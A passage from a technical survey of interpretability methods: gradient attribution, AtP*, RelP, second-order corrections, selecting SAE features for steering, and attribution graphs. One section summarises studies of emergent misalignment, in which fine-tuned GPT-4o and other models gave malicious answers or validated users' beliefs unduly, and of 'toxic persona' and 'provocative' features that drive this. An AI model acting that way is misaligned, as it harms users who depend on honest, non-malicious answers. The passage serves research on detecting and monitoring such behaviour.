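For Pythia's neurons, patching the value after the nonlinear function reduced the error to 4.3%. This removes one source of curvature from the path. The estimate is poor for the residual stream because replacing the whole state is a large change. An SAE feature is only a small part of that state, so its estimate should be more accurate.

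A test on GPT-2 Small is consistent with this. It used indirect object identification, a standard task in which "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should continue with "John". For about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the real effects. It isn't clear why the correlation was so much lower for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude is far more capable, and ablating a feature to zero may change the model more than swapping names in a prompt does. A few large effects can also dominate a correlation.

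### Integrated gradients

If the slope changes along the way, we can average it. Integrated gradients moves the feature gradually from its current activation to the baseline and averages the slope over the whole path:

E_i = a_i ∫₀¹ g(h − s a_i d_i) · d_i ds

Here s runs from 0, where the feature is intact, to 1, where it is gone. For feature A, the slope is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average is 1, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 2, the exact effect. The result is exact because the integral of a slope is the total change. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the slope over a few steps. With five steps and the slope taken at the start of each, the estimate for A is 2.4.

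However, using a separate path for each feature requires several backward passes per feature, which takes more computation than ablating the feature once. Moving all features towards the baseline together lets them share the same passes, but the result no longer gives each feature's ablation effect.

Suppose the toy model had two "France" features, each adding 1 to the third coordinate. Removing either one switches the last block off and lowers the logit difference by 2. Plain gradient attribution correctly gives 2 for each. The shared path gives 1 for each, because removing both also lowers the logit difference by only 2, and the method divides this between them. Both results are reasonable, depending on whether we want the effect of removing one feature or its share of the effect of removing both.

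### Flat slopes and cancelling effects

The error in feature A's score does little harm in a search, because a researcher who then ablates A will find that its effect is 2, not 4. An estimate of zero is worse, because nobody would think to test the feature. Suppose we start from the state without A and estimate the effect of restoring it. The block is off, so its slope and the estimate are both zero, although the real effect is again 2.

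Kramár and colleagues focus on such false negatives and find two common causes. One is saturated attention: when only one key changes, an attention weight is an S-shaped function of the match score, nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the score then falls to −2, an estimate based on that slope gives a drop in weight of 0.02, but the actual drop is 0.88.

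Their improved method, AtP*, avoids this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For one query, the estimate is the sum over positions of

(new weight − old weight) × (gradient of F with respect to that weight)

Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. It would take more for SAE features, since each feature changes the queries and keys differently.

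The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the two parts cancel and the score is zero. AtP* addresses this with a method Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the layer that carries the indirect effect is blocked, the result is the direct effect of 1.

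The AtP* paper tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each method, it counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest real effects when patching in order of estimated importance. Plain gradient estimates beat all the alternatives, such as patching components in groups, and AtP* improved on them by recovering some components they had missed. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. The study measured how well the methods rank components, not how accurately they estimate the sizes of effects.

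Even corrected estimates can miss effects, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and compare the results for subsets that contain a given component with those for subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the missed effects without a separate run for each component.

### Relevance-based rules

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the attribution formula but replaces g with a vector from a modified backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* describes this vector as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but different derivatives. RelP takes as much compute as the plain estimate.

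One RelP rule applies to the nonlinear functions in MLP blocks. GELU, a common choice, multiplies its input u by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on u, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. At u = −1, GELU outputs −0.16 and its slope is −0.08, so the gradient predicts that raising the input will lower the output. RelP uses a slope of 0.16 instead, which correctly predicts that raising the input to 0 will raise the output by 0.16. In effect, RelP replaces the slope at a point with the average slope between that point and zero.

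Another rule treats each normalization's divisor as a constant, as direct logit attribution does. Without this rule, the attributions of all the parts of the final hidden state add up to zero under RMSNorm, whatever the logit difference is. This happens because doubling the state leaves the logits unchanged, so the slope along the state is zero. A third rule, for MLPs that multiply two signals together, gives each signal half of the credit.

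These rules do not fix the error in the toy example. RelP also gives A a score of 4, because the constant factor for an active ReLU-type function like the last block's is 1, the same as its slope.

On real models, RelP often correlates much better with real patching than plain gradients do. Jafari and colleagues measured both correlations on 100 prompts from the indirect-object task. Each cell lists the correlation for plain gradients first, then for RelP.

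| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP helps most for MLP outputs in GPT-2, where plain gradients are almost useless. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP is better than plain gradients but still unreliable. These tests replaced whole outputs, where plain gradients do worst, so RelP probably helps less for single SAE features.

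The evidence on features comes from the subject–verb task in Pythia-70M. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring SAE features, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Features chosen with RelP preserved about as much performance as those chosen with ten-step integrated gradients, and RelP used a fraction of the compute. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance.

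### Second-order corrections

A gradient describes a straight line, and the next improvement is to add a curve. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the slopes themselves change, the estimate for ablating a feature becomes

E_i ≈ a_i (g · d_i) − ½ a_i² (d_i · H d_i)

Suppose the toy model's last block added half the square of the third coordinate to Paris. A's attribution would still be 4 and its exact effect 2. The second derivative is 1, so the correction subtracts ½ × 2² × 1 = 2 and gives the right answer. The correction does nothing for the original block, because that block's second derivative is zero at the current state and it bends only further along the path.

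Zhang and Wang computed this term for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, and correcting only for the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function made the estimates worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang also split the change into five steps and corrected each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects.

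| Model and task | Gradient | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, as it does in Pythia. The Gemma result is puzzling because integrated gradients used a separate path for each component, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. The error was still 41% after ten steps, so the slope changes very sharply somewhere along the path or part of the error has another source.

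Gradient errors can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated names, and its real effect of 0.77 ranks seventh in the model. The gradient estimate is 0.17, which ranks it 27th, low enough that most researchers would ignore it. The second-order estimate of 0.40 raises it to 12th. On the SAE features in GPT-2 Small, the second-order correction cut the average error by 81–86%, but those errors were already tiny.

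The main difficulty is that the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while real patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang propose saving compute with a reliability score that flags which estimates need correction. But the score is the size of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate, so computing it already requires computing the correction. Their work is more useful for diagnosing where the errors come from than for replacing ablation.

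### Learning from a few exact measurements

In October 2026, two of the same researchers presented a method that needs less compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes actually patching a small number of components, then using the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. This works if the errors share a pattern.

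On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. Guided-AP first patches a sample drawn evenly from components with high, middling and low scores. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components, which leaves the order of those estimates, from most negative to most positive, unchanged. It uses its remaining measurements to patch the components with the highest scores. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the highest-scoring components for the same running time.

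The gradient estimate for a given component tends to have a similar error across prompts of the same task. If it overestimates a head's effect by 2 on several prompts, it is sensible to subtract 2 on the next. Corrections learned this way cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75–79%, without exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the effects measured on the initial prompts as the averages gave errors 6 to 15 times as large, so the gradient estimates still provided a lot of information. The researchers project that the computation saved will offset the initial measurements within a few thousand prompts.

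These experiments used neurons and attention heads. For SAE features with a baseline of zero, the shared correction should apply only to active features, because the estimated effect of an inactive feature is exactly right at zero.

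## Selecting features by attribution or by activation

To steer or remove a behaviour, researchers have to choose which features to change. They often choose by activation, taking the features whose activations differ most between text that shows the behaviour and text that doesn't. But a feature can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it.

Suppose the toy model has a fourth coordinate that neither the last block nor the unembedding matrix reads. A feature C, "European travel", writes only to this coordinate and always has the same activation as feature A, "France". The activations of C and A therefore differ by the same amount between prompts that lead to "Paris" and other prompts. But the gradient along C is zero, so its attribution is zero, and ablating it doesn't change the model's output.

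*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, shows that selecting features by activation often fails. It ranked SAE features by the difference in their average activation between negative and positive English examples. Steering with the top ten features together had the expected effect in only three layers of Gemma-3-4B, five of Qwen3.5-9B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Even in those layers, only a small fraction of the ten strongly controlled negation when steered one at a time.

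### Shortlisting by activation, then steering

One remedy is to treat the activation ranking as a shortlist and test each feature in the list. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on incorrect data in a narrow domain, such as bad car-maintenance advice, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, they measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.

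Ten features stood out for their control over misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. It ranked tenth by increase in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A shortlist of 100 would have included only four of the ten, and any strong feature outside the top 1,000 would still have been missed.

### OpenAI's paired completions

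In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who had both worked on that study, replaced the activation shortlist with one based on attribution. They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model answered some prompts inconsistently, giving a misaligned answer on some attempts and an aligned one on others. From these answers they collected 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one aligned completion of the same prompt.

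For a given completion, feature i's attribution at each prompt token is

−(g · d_i) ((h − h̄) · d_i)

where g is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the hidden state h, and h̄ is the average hidden state over many prompts. The researchers averaged this over tokens, took the difference between the misaligned and the aligned completion, and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference.

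Later text doesn't affect earlier positions, so the prompt's hidden states are identical for both completions, and comparing activations there would give a difference of zero for every feature. The attributions can still differ, but only because the gradients differ, meaning that a push along a given direction would favour one completion over the other.

For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. They steered the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it, then had GPT-5 grade the answers. More features on the attribution list changed misalignment in each direction, and the list's average effect was larger. Its features' vocabulary projections also made sense. The first feature's direction was close to the token "outrage", the second's to "murdering"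 and the fourth's to "fraudulent".

They repeated the experiment with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Attribution again found more features that could steer the behaviour than activation did, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature came first by attribution in both experiments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Its projection includes "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments, and the text the model produces when steered with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Someone who saw only its activating texts would probably have labelled it "political argument" and had little reason to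 connect it with either behaviour.

The formula uses a dot product in place of the activation and ignores the SAE's encoder, so an inactive feature can still receive a high attribution. For example, if an active feature has an activation of 4, an inactive feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the active one's gets a dot product of 2. Steering can't reveal this error because it uses only the direction d_i and works whether or not the feature was active on the original prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that attribution finds directions that can produce a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the selected features caused the original completions.

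The attribution list comes from paired completions of one model, while the activation list comes from the difference between two models, so the lists differ in more than the score. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the pairing, which removes much of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

### What activations leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues give a more general reason why activations can mislead. They call a score observational if it depends only on the hidden states and outputs that occur on natural prompts. Observational scores include correlations, differences in average activation, rank tests and the coefficients of linear probes.

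Such data show how the model behaves only at the states the prompts produced. With two prompts, for example, they don't show how the output changes along any direction perpendicular to the difference between the two states. Adding any slope in that direction to the function that computes the output would leave both observations unchanged, so steering along it could have an effect of any size and either sign.

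In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the observed states varied in at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. With more prompts, the states would cover more directions, so the argument is strongest for small prompt sets. It also applies only to someone who ignores the network itself, because a researcher who has the weights can compute the missing slopes with a backward pass.

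To find out where observational scores go wrong, Guo and colleagues turned them into predictions. They fitted a linear regression of the output on the dot product of d_i with the hidden state at the last position, and used its slope to predict the effect of an intervention. The regression's prediction differs from the gradient attribution by exactly three terms:

prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

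The toy model can illustrate all three. As in the discussion of Stein's lemma, A's activation is 4 in half of the prompts and 0 in the other half, so the last block adds either 6 or 0 to the Paris logit.

| Term | Source of the difference | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | the slope across prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt | the slope for A is 1.5 across prompts, but 1 on average at each prompt |
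| Omitted-variable term | the feature varies together with something that the intervention leaves alone | C always accompanies A, so its regression slope is also 1.5, but steering with C does nothing |
| Edit–gradient covariance | the intervention makes larger changes where the model is more sensitive | ablating A removes 4 where the slope is 2, and nothing where the slope is 0 |

In this example, the regression happens to be more accurate than the gradient-based attribution. It correctly predicts that ablating A lowers the Paris logit by 3 on average, while the attribution predicts 4. The regression is correct because ablating A puts the model in a state that already occurs in the other half of the prompts. Most interventions on real models produce states that don't occur in the data.

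### How the predictions compare

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on the same four models they had used to test gradient estimates. Their main observational method was FDFI, which measures feature importance while allowing for dependence between features. For the features they selected with FDFI, the median attribution was only 3–5% as large as the regression coefficient. When they instead selected features for their large coefficients, those coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of small steering steps.

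For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349, and FDFI selects 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked feature raises the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd removes a vector a quarter as long but raises the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. On a standardized log-probability scale, gradients predicted changes of 0.012 for the first feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

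The researchers present this only as an illustration, because they chose it from cases where attribution did better. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.01.

Across many ablations, the regression correctly predicted the sign of the effect in only 17–35% of the cases where there was one, depending on the model, compared with the 91–97% already reported for gradients. The regression's result is worse than chance largely because of the scoring. The regression uses only the last position, so it predicts no change for a feature that never fires there, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. Regressions on averages over all the prompt's positions mostly avoid this problem, but they still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16–54% of features and overstated the size of the effect.

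The methods also choose different features. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues identified which of the features selected by FDFI had the largest steering response per unit of change. The table shows how often each score ranked that feature first. Random choice would pick it in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

| Ranked by | Steering by 1 standard deviation | By 10 standard deviations | By the maximum activation | By 5 times the maximum |
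|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Regression coefficient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The observational scores do no better than chance here, while attribution is perfect for small steps. Its advantage nearly disappears at five times the maximum activation, so steering that strongly requires testing the features at that strength.

In a further test, the researchers used each method to choose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts, then ablated those features together on other prompts. The features chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or regression coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than those chosen by a simple difference in average activation in 24 combinations, and than those chosen by FDFI in 23. But FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B, and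 its overall disadvantage was within the margin of uncertainty. A good observational score can therefore select a useful set of features even when it can't identify the strongest one. The test also scores methods only by effect size, and the largest effects aren't always the ones a researcher wants.

### Input features and output features

A gradient measures how a feature would affect one particular output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the vocabulary projection to find features that are good for steering in general. It computes two scores from the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each feature's projection.

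The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce them. The researchers add a large multiple of the feature's direction while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then find the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Since the vocabulary is large, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is roughly the gain in probability. Each feature takes one forward pass and needs no examples of the concept.

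In Gemma-2-2B, feature 9508 in layer 8 has forms of "primary" at the top of its projection and fires on the same word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its projection, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. Both projections are easy to read, so you can't tell from a clear projection alone which feature will steer well.

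In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Both were low in between. The few features that scored high on both often produced words that tend to follow their top token. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Removing features with low output scores improved steering. Without a filter, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's top 20. With a minimum output score of 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4, whereas removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success depend on the same tokens.

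AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because it uses a language model to judge whether the steered text expresses a given concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
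| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, AxBench's published result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the reported gain appeared in the rerun before any filtering, possibly because the rerun used different instructions or because the judge's scores vary. Relative to the rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. The filter also drops a concept from the average when its feature scores too low, so the filtered results cover an easier set of concepts than the published ones. Filtering clearly helps, but the SAE features still did much worse than prompting the model.

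Arad and colleagues also replace the hidden state with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which drops the reconstruction error. The measured effect then combines the change in the feature with the removal of that error, as the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. Adding a_i d_i to the original state avoids this.

Such filters can also be too permissive. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make models refuse harmful requests. They first kept the 300 features that differed most in how often they fired on task-related and neutral text, then filtered out any that had little effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 passed the filter, and each raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points at some steering strength. It seems unlikely that all 300 represent refusal. They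 did not test random directions for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this effect would come from steering strongly in any direction.

### Are single-token features necessary?

Activations should be the best guide to a feature's effect when the feature fires on a single word and its variants, because there is little doubt about what activates it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such features in Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. They selected features whose decoder directions were close to the embedding of one token, then ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other features of the same SAE with similar activations.

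In 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating single-token features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than ablating the controls. However, this result is about the average feature in a layer, and many individual effects were small. For content nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.06 logits, and only 13% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52 logits, and 58% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

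"Necessary" also has a narrow meaning here. A feature for "dog" fires when the model processes "dog" as input, but the logit measures how strongly the model predicts "dog" as the next word. A drop in the logit therefore doesn't show that the model needs the feature to process the word. In the Gemma models, some drop is almost inevitable because the input and output embeddings are tied, so a direction close to a token's embedding also raises its logit. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the features with others equally close to a token's embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. The effect also appeared in 31 of 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings aren't tied.

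The size of the effect depends on depth, as one would expect from Arad and colleagues' scores. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. Early ablations changed the logit lens readings at subsequent layers more than late ones did.

The result also depends on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of SAEs and in 18 of 25 with another. After the ablation, a token kept roughly its old rank in the logit lens at the same layer for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope family, compared with 62–71% for most other families. But Cho and colleagues ran the full-depth LlamaScope tests only on Llama-based models, so the model may account for part of the gap. They recommend repeating causal tests after any switch to a different SAE, even on the same model.

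### When activations are enough

Selecting features by activation is still appealing because it needs only forward passes. This saves a modest amount of computation, since attribution can score every feature with one backward pass. But attribution also requires a target output, which someone exploring an unfamiliar model may not have. Comparing activations requires only two sets of texts, or two models and one set.

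The resulting features sometimes work well for steering. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) chose three features per language by activation difference and used them to steer Gemma-3-12B. Steering at the last layer raised accuracy on a multilingual test of everyday reasoning by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Language may be an easy case, because it is a property of nearly every token in a text. Even so, Qian and Scherrer's small sets of language features failed to switch a model's output to English.

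Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that activation scores are useful on average but unreliable for individual features. On a sentiment task, steering Llama-2-7B with the features that differed most in average activation raised the success rate from 38% to 60%, compared with 45% for adding the average difference between whole hidden states. Adding more features eventually stopped helping. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets beat the original top 100.

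An SAE often splits a concept among several similar features, and some of them get low scores even though they steer the model about as well as the others. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. Adding them raised the average success rate in every setting they tested, by up to 4.5 percentage points.

Activations are best suited to monitoring, because a monitor only has to predict a behaviour, and a feature can do that without causing it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the increase in activation of the "toxic persona" feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed incorrect examples into the fine-tuning data, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Clear misalignment appeared only at 25%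 incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

The researchers had already identified the toxic persona feature by steering models with a known problem, which is easier than detecting an unknown one. So they also ranked features by how much their activation changed on the fine-tuning data, without using any prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone would also have to read through the other 96, but could do so before the model had given any misaligned answers.

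## Attribution graphs between features

An attribution graph traces the route by which "France" in the input affects the prediction "Paris", whereas gradient attribution can show only that "France" matters. The graph's nodes are input tokens, features at several layers, and output logits, and its edges estimate how strongly one node affects another. Because the edges are estimates, any step along a path through the graph can be wrong.

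### From one feature to the next

Suppose one SAE reads the hidden state at an earlier layer and another SAE reads it at a later layer. A later feature j fires if its encoder score, the match p_j, is high enough. To estimate how an earlier feature i affects that score, we push the hidden state along i's decoder direction, follow the push through the blocks in between with their Jacobian J, and see how far the later state moves along j's encoder direction:

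W_ji = e_j · J d_i

If E holds the later SAE's encoder directions as rows and D holds the earlier SAE's decoder directions as columns, the full table of slopes is W = EJD. The edge is the slope times the earlier feature's activation:

edge from i to j = W_ji a_i

This is gradient attribution with a baseline of zero, except that the quantity to explain is a later feature's score and not a logit.

In the toy model, a second SAE reads the state after the last block and finds a feature D, "say Paris". D's score is the first coordinate minus 1, and its activation follows from the ReLU rule. The final state is (2.6, 0.8, 2), so D's score and activation are both 1.6. The last block adds 2 to the first coordinate for each unit of A ("France"), and A's activation is 2, so the edge from A to D is 2 × 2 = 4. The edge from B ("a capital comes next") is 0.6. The last block also contributes a constant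 −2, because it responds only to the part of the third coordinate above 1, and D's offset contributes a constant −1. The total is 4 + 0.6 − 2 − 1 = 1.6.

J depends on the prompt, so each prompt has its own graph. Edges can also run from one token position to a later one.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs for Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Their main test was subject–verb agreement. Each example is a pair of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the graph is meant to explain the model's preference for one verb form over the other. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much this preference would change if a feature's activation were replaced with its value on the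 other input, and kept the features whose estimated effect was above a threshold.

In these graphs, the weight of an edge is the estimated change in the output that passes through that edge, which differs slightly from W_ji a_i. The weight is the product of the slope of the output with respect to the later feature, the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the change in the earlier feature. An edge therefore gets a low weight if the later feature hardly affects the output, even if the earlier feature strongly affects the later one.

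Marks and colleagues subtract the influence that passes through intermediate nodes, so that it isn't counted twice. In the toy model, all of A's influence on D passes through the last block. If the circuit has a node for that block's output, the route through that node accounts for the full slope of 2, which leaves a direct edge from A to D of 2 − 2 = 0.

The graph also includes the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes. The SAEs leave about 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and without error nodes the graph would omit any influence that passes through this unexplained part. An error node shows how much influence that is, but nobody can label the node.

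To check a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average and compare the resulting performance m(C) with that of the full model M and of the empty circuit ∅, in which every node is at its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 2.5, the faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. It should be close to 0, because a high score would mean the model can do the task without the circuit.

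On new examples, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed the performance, compared with hundreds of neurons. However, the feature circuits depend heavily on the residual stream's error nodes, and each error node is a whole vector that can carry far more information than one neuron. The researchers also left the first two layers intact in these tests, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones.

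Researchers labelled by hand every feature in a small circuit for subject-verb agreement in phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and attention then carries the subject's number to the clause's last word. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the model's performance on the task depends on parts outside it. The circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with this one.

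### Editing a classifier

In the same paper, Marks and colleagues used circuits to edit a classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels matched gender as well as profession. In a method they call SHIFT, the researchers then computed a circuit of 67 features, read through them, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table gives the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

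| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group's accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

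SHIFT with retraining nearly matches a classifier trained on the right data from the start. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. Ablating neurons chosen using balanced labels, which SHIFT doesn't need, worked much less well.

SHIFT's success provides little evidence about the edges, though, because SHIFT needs only a list of influential features and a person to read it. Any attribution method that produces a good list would work. Gender is also easy to recognise in a feature, and a reader might miss a subtler bias.

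### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

An edge between two SAE features usually passes through an MLP, which is nonlinear, so the edge's strength depends on how much the first feature is changed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using transcoders instead of SAEs. Both use a large dictionary of sparsely active features, but an SAE reconstructs a hidden state, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace the MLP.

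A perfect transcoder for the toy model's last block needs one feature, T ("retrieve the capital"), with encoder direction (0, 0, 1), an offset of −1 and a decoder vector of (2, 0, 0). T's activation is 1, and the edges from A to T and from T to the Paris logit are both 2. If A goes to zero, T's score drops from 1 to −1, so T switches off and the Paris logit falls by exactly 2. The SAE graph could not show this because the block's threshold was hidden inside the edge from A to D. In the transcoder graph, the threshold is at node T, where a reader can take it into account.

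Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often repeat the same feature from layer to layer, which keeps it strong, and one cross-layer feature can represent the whole series. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. Merging makes graphs easier to read but can hide real steps. Here, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

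When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the top token stayed the same on 50% of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. For any particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. They add the transcoders' errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt.

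This makes everything between two features linear. The Jacobian in the edge formula contains only the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and each feature's incoming edges add up to its score. But the match on the prompt is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the original model works the same way.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output through all routes at once. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of all the edges into the same node, which gives a matrix A of shares. The influence along a path is the product of its shares, and the sum over all paths is

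A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

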